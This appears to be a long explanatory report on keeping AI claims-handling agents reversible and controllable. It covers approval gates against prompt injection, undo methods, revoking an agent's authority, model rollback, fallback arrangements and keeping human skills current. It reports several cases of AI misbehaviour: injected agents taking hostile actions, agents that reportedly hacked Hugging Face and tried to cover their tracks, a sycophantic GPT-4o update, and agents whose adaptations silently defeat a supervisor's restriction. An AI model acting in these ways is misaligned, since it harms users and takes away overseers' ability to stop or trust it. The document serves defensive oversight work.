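Waghmare and Sufi applied a gate based on the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of agents that used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, the agent encountered hostile instructions planted in the material it read, an attack known as prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie the success to a particular action in 29 of them. A simple rule requiring approval before any change would have paused 18 of those 29 actions, while their gate would have paused all of them.

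The difference comes from how the gate treats outgoing data. Once an agent has read data during a session, the gate classifies any action that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page is such an action, because the requested address can contain a customer's details. All 11 additional catches depend on this treatment of web pages. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetching a page as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18.

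The gate did not reduce the number of approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, both about 1.6 requests per run. A rule that requested approval only for the most severe actions would have cut this to 1,087, but it would have caught only nine of the 29 attack actions. Saving a copy before each private file edit, which moves the edit into R1, removed only one request from the runs without an attack, because only one action qualified. An insurer might reasonably adopt the classes for better protection, but this evidence gives no reason to expect fewer interruptions. Recorded runs can't show whether a person would have refused the request, or what the agent would have tried next.

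### When undoing destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when somebody else has worked on the same material since the agent's mistake. They edited a text file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and compared three ways of undoing the first edit. Restoring a snapshot of the whole file removed the mistake but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A more cautious procedure restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since. It preserved the colleague's work but left the mistake for a person to fix. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's change. It worked in all four versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but it left the mistake for a person to fix when they were on the same line.

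The same loss occurred in the database tests, but it was easier to miss. After the agent's tool had created a table, a later user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its original state and destroyed the row. A test that only compared the database with its earlier state would have passed. In Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code, the documented way to undo an agent's latest change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the branch, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. The agent's change remained in place.

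The longer the insurer takes to notice a fault, the more the damage grows. If the agent misreads a policy clause for three weeks, restoring a backup from before the fault would also erase three weeks of handlers' notes and decisions. The insurer has to reverse the agent's changes one by one, so it needs a record of what each one replaced. Waghmare and Sufi tried this on a database by saving the old value and putting it back only if the entry still held what the agent had written. The method restored the entry even when other entries had changed, and left it alone when somebody else had since altered it. The database's own rollback command could not undo the changes, because the tool had made each one permanent before anyone could run the command.

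A tool's name is also not enough to tell whether its effects are reversible. Even a harmless-sounding action like closing a browser tab can lose an unsaved draft. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, text in a plain box came back in the Chromium and Firefox browsers they tested but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting buttons, did not come back in any of them.

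Waghmare and Sufi chose small artificial cases to test particular claims. The users in these cases took turns, whereas in a busy claims department someone may edit a file while an undo is running. The tests therefore show that certain undo methods can fail, but not how often they do. If a vendor calls an action restorable, it should be able to demonstrate the restoration to a buyer on a file that someone else has changed since the action.

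### Agents that keep their options open

Waghmare and Sufi rely on people to declare in advance what each tool does. Earlier researchers tried to build caution about irreversible steps into the agent itself. In a 2017 study that Waghmare and Sufi cite, Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to reset their surroundings, which helped the agents avoid states they could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues developed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for reducing the set of states it can still reach. An agent that smashes a window, for example, can no longer reach any state in which that window is intact. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes attainable utility preservation as a way to protect an agent's future options, measured by auxiliary rewards, which are scores on goals other than its main task.

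All three approaches concern the agent's own options. An agent may keep all its options while its supervisors lose theirs, for instance if they can no longer find the files without it. Han and Boyle instead ask which options the supervisors still have, especially the option to remove one of the system's capabilities.

### Stopping work the agent has handed on

An agent that resists threatens that option. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, would forbid the company's models to resist correction or shutdown. It would also require them to communicate in ways people can understand and to count any breach of the code as a failure, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg, 2026). That last rule addresses the concern that an AI may go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Mustafa Suleyman,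 the head of Microsoft AI, pointed to a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks. Microsoft opened the draft to public comment for six weeks and plans to train models on the code afterwards. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027.

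We don't yet know whether training on such a code will make models reliably accept shutdown. Even an agent that fully complies can leave work running in other systems. Suppose the claims agent has asked a payment company to pay 40 claims at midnight and has sent a batch of refusal letters to a printing contractor. At six in the evening, the insurer cancels the agent's task, revokes its credential (the digital key it uses to enter other systems) and confirms that the program has exited. The payment company may still pay the claims, and the contractor may still send the letters.

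Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why none of these steps is enough. In the main protocols for agents, cancellation is a request that the receiving system tries to carry out, and the attempt may fail. Revoking a credential may not affect other credentials derived from it, or work that another company accepted while the credential was valid. After a program exits on the insurer's computers, jobs may still be running on somebody else's. Credentials that expire unless regularly renewed limit the exposure, but only if the other system checks the credential when it acts.

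Shared systems make the problem harder. If the claims agent and the underwriting department use the same document-checking service, shutting it down would stop the underwriters' legitimate work. Leaving it running might let the claims agent's unfinished jobs continue as if the underwriters had ordered them. Zhu and Wang propose letting a job continue only if someone else's authority is sufficient for it without the agent's, and recording the job explicitly under that authority.

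Their procedure starts with a permanent record that the agent's authority has ended, after which nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every system that can turn a request into a real effect, such as a payment, then installs a barrier that rejects anything relying on the old authority. Each system must also account for what it accepted before installing its barrier. Messages in transit must be accounted for separately, since two companies can both truthfully report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. The procedure concludes that the authority is spent, that it is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient. Silence or a timeout never counts as proof that the work has stopped.

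Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases. In both runs that used cancellation alone, an action the agent had already started took effect after the cancellation. The same happened when they ended the agent's authority but installed no barrier. When they ended the authority and installed the barrier, the system rejected the late action, even after a restart. All 17 cases came out as specified, and a separately written checking program agreed. No real payment company or cloud provider took part, so the test supports the logic of the procedure but does not show that any provider can carry it out.

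For the insurer, the barrier depends largely on its contracts. If the printing contractor offers no way to inspect or block queued letters, the verdict will remain "insufficient evidence" however carefully the insurer behaves. The barrier also matters to the handlers who take over, because if they reopen an unfinished claim and pay it while the agent's payment is still queued, the customer is paid twice. The insurer should therefore confirm that the agent's queued payments are blocked or accounted for before anyone pays those claims by hand, and count the time this takes as part of its time to revert. Payments that went through before the barrier still stand, and recovering the money is separate work.

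A company that deploys an AI agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority may have trouble defending itself if the agent causes harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that harm from agents exceeding their instructions is now foreseeable because such incidents have been published. If so, a responsible director could not authorise an agent without these measures.

### Restrictions that stop working

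This kind of revocation removes all of one agent's authority. Supervisors often want something narrower, such as stopping one activity while the rest of the system carries on. Han and Boyle give the example of a delivery company run by a group of agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles and repair agents keep communications working. At first, every delivery needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes.

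As the agents improve, checkers start keeping verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication relays. Deliveries speed up, and every agent stays within its permissions. The next time the supervisor closes a region, the planners issue no routes for it, but vehicles keep arriving because a checker has sent a stored route to a dispatcher through a repaired relay. Nobody had noticed that the restriction no longer kept vehicles out, because routine performance and compliance both looked fine, and only an attempt to close a region could reveal the problem.

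The supervisor could have prevented this by adding a gate at the point of dispatch before the old restriction failed. The gate would block any vehicle without a current authorisation for its region, so stored routes would do no harm. Fresh routes first enabled the agents to deliver, and stored routes and repaired relays now let them continue. But this ability has effects only if the agents have permission to dispatch, and better planning alone does not weaken a control over that permission.

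Han and Boyle express the requirement with two limits. The risk ceiling, ε, is the highest acceptable probability that the prohibited effect still occurs. The service floor, u, is the least useful service that must continue. At any point in the system's history, the feasible interventions are

F = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u},

where J stands for any intervention that the supervisor is authorised and able to make. Risk is measured in the worst case over a fixed period, allowing for a declared list of ways in which the agents might adapt, repair the system or work together. The system stays reversible, in Han and Boyle's sense, as long as F is never empty. Individual interventions may drop out of it, provided that another one has taken over.

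Suppose, using invented numbers for the example, that the risk ceiling is 2 per cent and the service floor is 80 per cent of normal deliveries. Withholding routes is feasible at first because it carries a 1 per cent risk and preserves 95 per cent of deliveries. After the agents learn to store routes, its risk rises to 40 per cent and it is no longer feasible. A dispatch gate with a 1 per cent risk that preserves 90 per cent of deliveries would keep F from being empty. The revocability frontier, as Han and Boyle call it, is the lowest risk that any available intervention can achieve at each level of service. As the agents learn, the frontier can move until no point on it satisfies both limits.

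A supervisor can't observe risk directly and has to rely on records. Han and Boyle therefore separate an intervention that works from one that the records justify. If a log omits the fact that a dispatcher has delegated its authority to another agent, the gate may still be stopping every vehicle, but nobody can show that it is. They propose keeping a revocability record for each thing a supervisor must be able to stop. Suppose the insurer wants to be able to halt automatic payments on burst-pipe claims alone. Its record might look like this:

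| Entry | Burst-pipe payments |
|---|---|
| Intervention | The payment system refuses any burst-pipe payment without a current approval |
| Effect blocked | Automatic payment of burst-pipe claims |
| Adaptations assumed | Agents may reuse old assessments and pass claims to one another, but cannot change a claim's type |
| Evidence | Last month's test, in which all 50 attempted payments failed |
| Service to preserve | Normal payment of every other type of claim |
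| Triggers for a new check | A new route to payment, or permission for any agent to change a claim's type |

Filling in the assumptions is probably the most useful part. An agent that could relabel a burst pipe as storm damage would bypass this gate without breaking any rule about payments, and the insurer might not think of that until it had to write down why the gate should work. Unlike an audit log, the record is meant to be used before a change. Anyone proposing an update to the agents has to state which controls the update preserves, replaces or leaves without justification.

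Repairs need similar scrutiny, because a repair agent can't distinguish a failed relay from one the supervisor has cut. Han and Boyle suggest letting agents propose repairs while a process they cannot modify decides which ones to deploy. They also suggest, as a default open to debate, giving the right to restrict and the right to restore to different people. Stopping an activity needs less evidence than restarting it, so a narrow emergency restriction could take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards, while restoration would require new evidence and independent approval. The insurer's requirement names three people who may order the claims agent's withdrawal but nobody who may end it. It needs a rule for reinstatement, perhaps that the agent must first pass a new set of test claims and someone outside the claims department must agree. Payment approvals from before the withdrawal should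 not become valid again when the agent returns.

Han and Boyle present a research agenda and report no experiments. They propose comparing systems that optimise only for performance with others that add fixed gates, reassess their controls periodically or replace each control before it fails. Until someone makes this comparison, nobody knows how often agents adapt in ways that defeat a restriction in practice, or whether a simple gate usually suffices. The estimate of worst-case risk is also only as reliable as the list of adaptations it is based on, and the stored routes in their example are the kind that a supervisor would have left off. Han and Boyle admit that the gate is easy to add once the bypass is known.

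They treat total shutdown as an extreme case that meets any limit on risk but fails any minimum service level above zero. That is true when the agents are the only source of the service. With enough trained handlers, the insurer can switch off every agent, block their queued work and still deliver its minimum service level. It then has at least one feasible intervention that does not depend on predicting what the agents will learn.

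## Rolling back a model and continuing at reduced capability

If a claims agent gets worse after an update, the insurer would rather restore the last version that worked than take the drastic step of switching off every agent. If it can't, it would rather keep the agent running at reduced capability than lose its help entirely.

### Putting back the old version

Preparation starts with pinning, which means the insurer's software requests one exact version of a model instead of whatever the provider currently supplies under a general name. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT without changing its name (Willison, 2025). Pinning lets the insurer choose when to change models, though it also postpones improvements. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls letting software patches "bake in"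 as Chicago's chief information officer while others found the faults, and argues that organisations can no longer wait. That warning concerns security fixes, so the insurer can keep the model pinned while promptly patching the software around it.

The insurer needs more than a version number to restore the agent. *Why Rolling Back an AI Feature Is Harder Than Rolling Back Code*, a post on the engineer's blog tianpan.co, lists four layers that change separately: the model, the prompt (its standing instructions), the tools it calls and the documents it consults. Suppose the insurer adopts a new model and rewrites the prompt to use a new repair-price tool. If it later restores only the model, the old model will receive instructions written for the new one, and the insurer will be running a combination that nobody has tested. To avoid this, it has to save all four layers under one label and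 restore them together.

The new version can begin in shadow mode, where it decides live claims but nobody acts on its decisions, and then take over a small share of the claims. With 5 per cent of the traffic, it decides 50 claims a day. If the old version gets 3 per cent wrong and the new one 6 per cent, reviewers will find about three errors a day instead of one or two, which is too small a difference to rule out chance. After ten days they can expect 30 errors in 500 claims instead of 15, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

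The insurer should set the rollback trigger before the release, because afterwards the people who championed the new version may dispute whether the figures are bad. A limit of 25 errors in those 500 claims would reject an equally good version about once in a hundred releases and catch the version with twice as many errors about 85 per cent of the time.

If a setting determines which version receives the claims, an engineer on duty can revert to the previous version in minutes without releasing new code, as tianpan.co points out.

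Repairing the decisions already made takes much longer. If a faulty version ran for 15 working days, it decided 15,000 claims, and the thirty remaining handlers, rechecking eight a day each, would need about 62 working days. The restored version could instead decide the same claims again, leaving handlers to recheck only those where the two versions differ. If they differ on a tenth, the handlers would finish in just over six days, but they would miss every claim that both versions got wrong in the same way.

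Rollback also works badly if the restored version reads what the faulty one wrote. Suppose the faulty version added "inconsistent account of damage" to 900 customers' files. The restored version will read those notes when it decides the customers' next claims, and may treat them as facts. Programmers who revert code have a similar problem with corrupted data, but a plausible but wrong sentence in a case file is much harder to find than a broken entry in a database. The insurer therefore has to label every note, from the start, with the version that wrote it.

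### What OpenAI took back

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In a post on 29 April, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rollback was complete for free users and he hoped it would reach paying users later that day. Noticing the fault and deciding to act took about three days, and restoring the earlier version took roughly one more. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, and the rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on an impulse the model encouraged.

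According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI attributed the tone to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings. The update might well have passed a trial release judged by the same ratings. An insurer has a similar problem, because customers are unlikely to complain when its agent overpays them.

The later history of GPT-4o shows how much users' access to an earlier model can depend on the provider's goodwill. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers, but it retired the model again in early 2026. tianpan.co's *The Cost of Reversal* describes petitions with thousands of signatures and an organised #Keep4o campaign. It also cites a distinction between people who had built the model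 into their work and people who had become emotionally attached to it. The first reversal showed that restoring the model was technically easy, but subscribers had no lasting claim to it, and OpenAI did not reverse the second removal.

A business can no longer roll back to a model version once the provider retires it. Suppose the provider retires the insurer's pinned version on 30 June, and the insurer wants two weeks of limited release and a month of full use with the successor while it can still switch back. It has to start by the middle of May. If it switches on the last day, it can't return to the old version if the successor performs badly.

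People's habits don't revert with the software either. The blog claims that users were furious when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update because they had built their work around it. It offers no evidence, and in Neowin's account the backlash was against the update itself. The general point is still plausible. Handlers who have learned that the agent's draft refusals are reliable will skim them, and may keep skimming after a rollback to a version that makes more mistakes. tianpan.co suggests watching how often staff edit or override the AI after a rollback, and how many return to the manual route. It also recommends giving users notice and a grace period with the old behaviour. That is good advice for a planned retirement, but not for a model that is wrongly refusing claims.

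### When the service is up and the answers are wrong

ChatGPT kept answering after the sycophantic update, so a monitor that checked only whether replies arrived would have shown nothing unusual. This kind of silent degradation can happen even when the model is pinned. The policy documents that the agent consults may go out of date, or a supplier's tool may start returning repair prices without tax in a field that used to include it.

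Test claims with known answers are probably the best defence. Under the insurer's requirement, the agent is tested on a batch of 200 every 12 hours, and more than 10 errors in a batch trigger a withdrawal. If each batch is a fresh sample and the agent normally gets 2 per cent wrong, the test would raise about two false alarms a year. If the error rate rose to 8 per cent, the next batch would detect it more than 90 per cent of the time. A rise to 5 per cent would be detected in a single batch about 40 per cent of the time, and within three batches about 80 per cent of the time.

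These odds hold only if the test claims resemble the real ones. A batch drawn from last year's files is a poor test of how the model handles a new kind of electric-car battery damage, so the insurer also needs people to review a random sample of current decisions. It can run a different provider's model on the same sample and investigate when the two models start to disagree more often. This also keeps the other model tested in case the insurer needs it.

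Overall figures, such as the share of claims refused or the average payment, are easy to monitor but hard to interpret. A storm can change both even if the agent has no fault. According to tianpan.co, business results often lag by days or weeks, whereas changes in how staff use the AI appear sooner.

### A ladder of reduced operation

When there is no good version to restore, the insurer can switch to progressively less capable arrangements, an approach called graceful degradation. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products describes the basic pattern, in which the system hands over to an earlier technology, a simpler model or a person once performance falls below a set threshold. The guidance is meant for cases where the AI is too uncertain to act. An insurer can't rely on the model's uncertainty alone, because a degraded model may be confident and wrong.

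The daily figures below are invented, and they assume 50 available handlers and 1,000 new claims.

| Arrangement | Trigger | What the insurer loses | Claims decided per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider's model | The main provider is unreachable for ten minutes, or its model fails the test claims | Familiarity, since the new model makes different mistakes | 1,000 |
| Smaller model on the insurer's own computers | Both providers are unreachable, or both models fail | Automatic decisions; the model only summarises files, and each handler decides 12 a day | 600 |
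| Fixed rules | The local model fails or its summaries prove unreliable | Any reading of free text; the rules pay 150 simple claims and handlers decide the rest unaided | 550 |
| Human queue | Reviewers find errors in the rules, or a regulator halts automated decisions | All automation | 400 |
| Suspension | The payment system is down, or too few handlers are available for urgent claims | All decisions; staff only register new claims | 0 |

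The insurer does not have to try every fallback. If hostile instructions hidden in customers' documents are misleading the agent, they may also mislead a second provider's model, so the insurer should switch directly to fixed rules or people.

The higher rungs are useful partly because they give managers time to call in trained handlers. The requirement allows 24 hours to get the handlers working, and a second provider can keep claims moving in the meantime. On the lower rungs, undecided claims build up. Five working days on fixed rules would leave 2,250 claims undecided, and five days of suspension would leave 5,000, some from people who can't live in their homes.

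According to Microsoft's guidance, a fallback may come too late to help, or the person taking over may not notice the signal or know what to do next. Frequent switching also disrupts the work, so the insurer should require the main model to process new test claims correctly and stay stable for several hours before returning work to it.

### How much a second provider helps

A provider that is available 99.5 per cent of the time is down for

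0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year.

If a second provider is equally reliable and its failures are unrelated to those of the main one, both are down together for only

0.005² × 8,760 = 0.22 hours,

or about 13 minutes. But now suppose that a fifth of each provider's outages hit both at once, perhaps because they rent the same cloud computers. Joint downtime becomes

[0.2 × 0.005 + (0.8 × 0.005)²] × 8,760 ≈ 8.9 hours.

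Nearly all of this comes from the shared outages. Replacing the second provider with one that never failed on its own would save eight minutes a year, while halving the shared fraction would save more than four hours. An insurer choosing a second provider should therefore care more about what the two providers have in common than about the second one's advertised reliability. That includes the insurer's own systems, such as a single login service that staff use to reach both.

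The 13-minute figure is also correct only if switching is instant. If the main provider fails 20 times a year and the insurer needs ten minutes each time to notice and switch, it loses over three hours. Keeping a second model ready to cover outages is a much smaller job than changing providers permanently.

Two failures in November 2026 showed how routine changes can get past safeguards and disrupt much more than intended. On 12 November, Microsoft's office services failed for many customers worldwide. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* puts the disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes. That is more than half the downtime allowed in a year by a 99.5 per cent availability target, but a service with no other failure that year could still report 99.7 per cent availability.

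Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows configuration on its email gateway servers. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had shifted traffic from its Teams messaging service onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Each condition was normal, and even the combination would have been harmless without the defect. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed traffic, in what Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) calls a "cascading failure". AI providers could have a similar failure if the customers of a failed provider all switched to the same alternative at once.

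The outage took down Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, along with email, Teams and shared files. A business whose fallback for Copilot was staff coordinating by email would have lost both. Recovery was slow partly because Microsoft restored services gradually and checked stability at each stage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

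The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the country. Instability spread across 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it did not attribute all of them directly to the stop. The trouble followed work on the agency's communications network. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. But the head of the FAA told Congress that the preliminary root cause was the "bad installation" of a router (ABC News, 2026, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*).

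The FAA had backup communications, but according to Roda's *When nobody checks the work*, they ran on the same network, so the shared fraction in the calculation above was close to one. The agency could still suspend departures, because aircraft that have not taken off can safely wait.

Neither failure has been linked to AI. Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI or agents. The FAA had expanded an AI planning system nationwide three days before the ground stop, but officials did not connect the expansion to the stop. The failures are relevant because AI services depend on similar networks and servers, and on the people who change them.

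### What stays after the system has gone

Uptime figures also leave out the changes an AI system has already made to the organisation around it. Frimpong calls the lasting remains of a withdrawn system "AI debris" and sorts them into six kinds. Records may still contain the system's classifications. Procedures may still assume its outputs, as when a claims form requires a risk score that nothing now produces. Staff may have lost skills, and the public may have lost trust. People harmed by the system's decisions may still be waiting for redress, and there may be nobody responsible for fixing these problems.

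The evidence for the six kinds is uneven. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, official inquiries documented harm that outlasted the algorithm, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Frimpong's other example is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, which rated applicants from one to five stars and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". No independently verified account shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judged people after the company abandoned it, and Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence is an inference.

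Frimpong proposes a withdrawal protocol that an auditor could check. Early on, the organisation freezes the "decision footprint", meaning the system's outputs, logs and data as they stood at withdrawal. The insurer should do this before a rollback overwrites anything. The organisation then looks for contaminated records, compares its procedures with those it used before the AI, keeps a channel open for appeals and names an officer responsible for the remaining harm.

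The protocol is untested. Its main difficulty, which Frimpong recognises, is that an organisation that follows it honestly produces the evidence most likely to be used against that organisation, while a competitor that deletes its logs avoids this risk. Frimpong therefore expects adoption mainly where regulators or large customers insist on it, with some legal protection for candid reporting, as in aviation. An insurer could still follow part of the protocol in its own interest, because without the frozen records it can't tell which of its 15,000 decisions to reopen.

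Frimpong's test for lost skill is whether staff could competently do the work today without the system. An insurer needs to ask this before it withdraws its AI agent.

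## Keeping people able to do the work without AI

To decide claims without the agent, the insurer needs enough handlers whose skills are current. Those handlers also need access to the information behind each decision, tools that work when the AI does not, and legal authority to decide. A shortage of any of these limits how many claims the insurer can settle. For example, if it has 50 trained handlers but only 35 may authorise payments, it can settle 280 claims a day instead of 400.

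A headcount can hide such a shortage. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example from academic publishing. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 60 per cent, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who reconcile the reviews and help decide on papers, grew by only 32 per cent. In a claims department, the scarce people are probably the senior handlers who approve large refusals. In *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) warn that a team can look well coordinated and still be fragile if every difficult case ends up with the same specialist.

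Managers can check staff lists, logins and payment limits from their desks, but skill is harder to check because it can fade without changing any of these records. According to Frimpong, organisations often wrongly assume that lost skill will return by itself once the AI is removed.

### Evidence from hospitals and cockpits

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months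 afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 examinations they carried out without it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations nearly doubled. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. Detection fell furthest at the two centres where it had been highest, which may partly be unusually good results returning to normal. Zhou (2025) adds in a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,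 that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Another reason for caution is that in the study's later months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations they did with the tool, still below their earlier unaided rate. Chance could explain that gap. If it is real, either the doctors had lost more skill than the tool could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would also explain part of the fall in unaided detection.

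The newer *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool, and counted growths of at least 5 mm, whether or not they were adenomas. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the tool and 27.2 per cent after giving it up. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. However, the margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

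Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip during AI use and recover afterwards. That would reassure a hospital that gives up its tool permanently, but it would be less help to an insurer, whose handlers have to perform well from the start of an outage.

An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unaided detection. That study covered one centre, and its research team included developers of the AI tool. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems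 a fair summary of the evidence on colonoscopy.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. They also cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well pilots flew a manual precision approach. Pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that practice improved their flying. Still, an insurer counting on former handlers should ask when they last decided a claim rather than how many years they spent doing it.

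People hired after the AI arrives may never acquire the skill. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, AI help affected how well people learned to use a programming library (a collection of ready-made code), and the effect depended on how they used the help. The experiment studied people learning something new, so it does not show that experts forget what they already know.

Other studies also link AI use to weaker learning. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on later unaided exams, but a version that gave hints without answers caused no such loss. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase when they could request AI help. Those who requested it did worse once it was gone, though people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. *When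 the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. Signs that users were letting AI do their practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite international contests.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI help can improve immediate performance while leaving later unaided ability flat or reduced. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, partly because existing records track how people use AI much better than what they learn. Similarly, the insurer knows how many claims its department decided yesterday, but not how many its newest handler could have decided alone.

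### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how a sensible organisation could let its skills go. The organisation has to catch a certain kind of error, with help from trained staff and an automated checker. How well it can tell faulty work from sound work is measured by a number called d′, which combines three sources of evidence:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker.

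The baseline of 0.25 represents what people could detect without special training. When the checker fails, its contribution drops to zero. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work, they catch a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Practice and training cost money, and skill fades without them. The organisation chooses the skill level that minimises the combined cost of upkeep and missed errors. The table shows the results for three different checkers, each of which fails after a long period of working normally.

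| Checker | Checker's contribution to d′² | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These outcomes are simulated using illustrative parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation, but they show the mechanism clearly. At a skill level of 0.48, an organisation could catch about ten percentage points more errors by adding one unit of skill alongside the weak checker, but the same unit would add only about 0.2 points alongside the strong checker. Practice is no longer worthwhile with the strong checker, so that organisation keeps none of it and relies on a little training.

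The model assumes a careful organisation that anticipates outages and bears the full loss from every missed error. Even with each checker down a fifth of the time, the strong one is still the better purchase, because over the long run the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with it and 15.0 per cent with the weak one. The danger is concentrated at the start of an outage. The long-run averages assume that errors are equally common at all times, which would be wrong if, say, a faulty software update both disabled the checker and introduced mistakes.

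A minimum standard would be fairly cheap in this model. If an organisation with the strong checker had to be able to catch at least half of the errors without it, its total costs would rise by about 15 per cent but would still be less than half of what they would be with the weak checker. Without such a standard, an organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. If it bears 30 per cent, as the insurer did in the earlier example, it catches 23 per cent of errors when the medium checker first fails, instead of 50 per cent.

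The central result depends on people and the checker being substitutes. A tool might give the organisation more reason to maintain skill if it made expert judgement more useful, perhaps by finding suspicious claims that only an experienced handler could interpret.

### Why retraining comes too late

A manager might reply that the insurer can retrain people when it needs them. But training takes time, and the people who are already skilled may leave or get rusty in the meantime. Gan and Gan illustrate this with an organisation that needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after an outage begins. If it starts at exactly 1, it falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before any help arrives. To stay at or above 1 throughout, it has to start with

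1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

If the insurer needs 50 handlers throughout a long outage, loses 10 per cent of them each month and can't put new ones to work until the fourth month, it has to start with 69. Training that is already under way reduces this number, but a plan to recruit trainees once the outage has begun does not. If ten trainees are certain to be ready two months into the outage, 57 handlers are enough.

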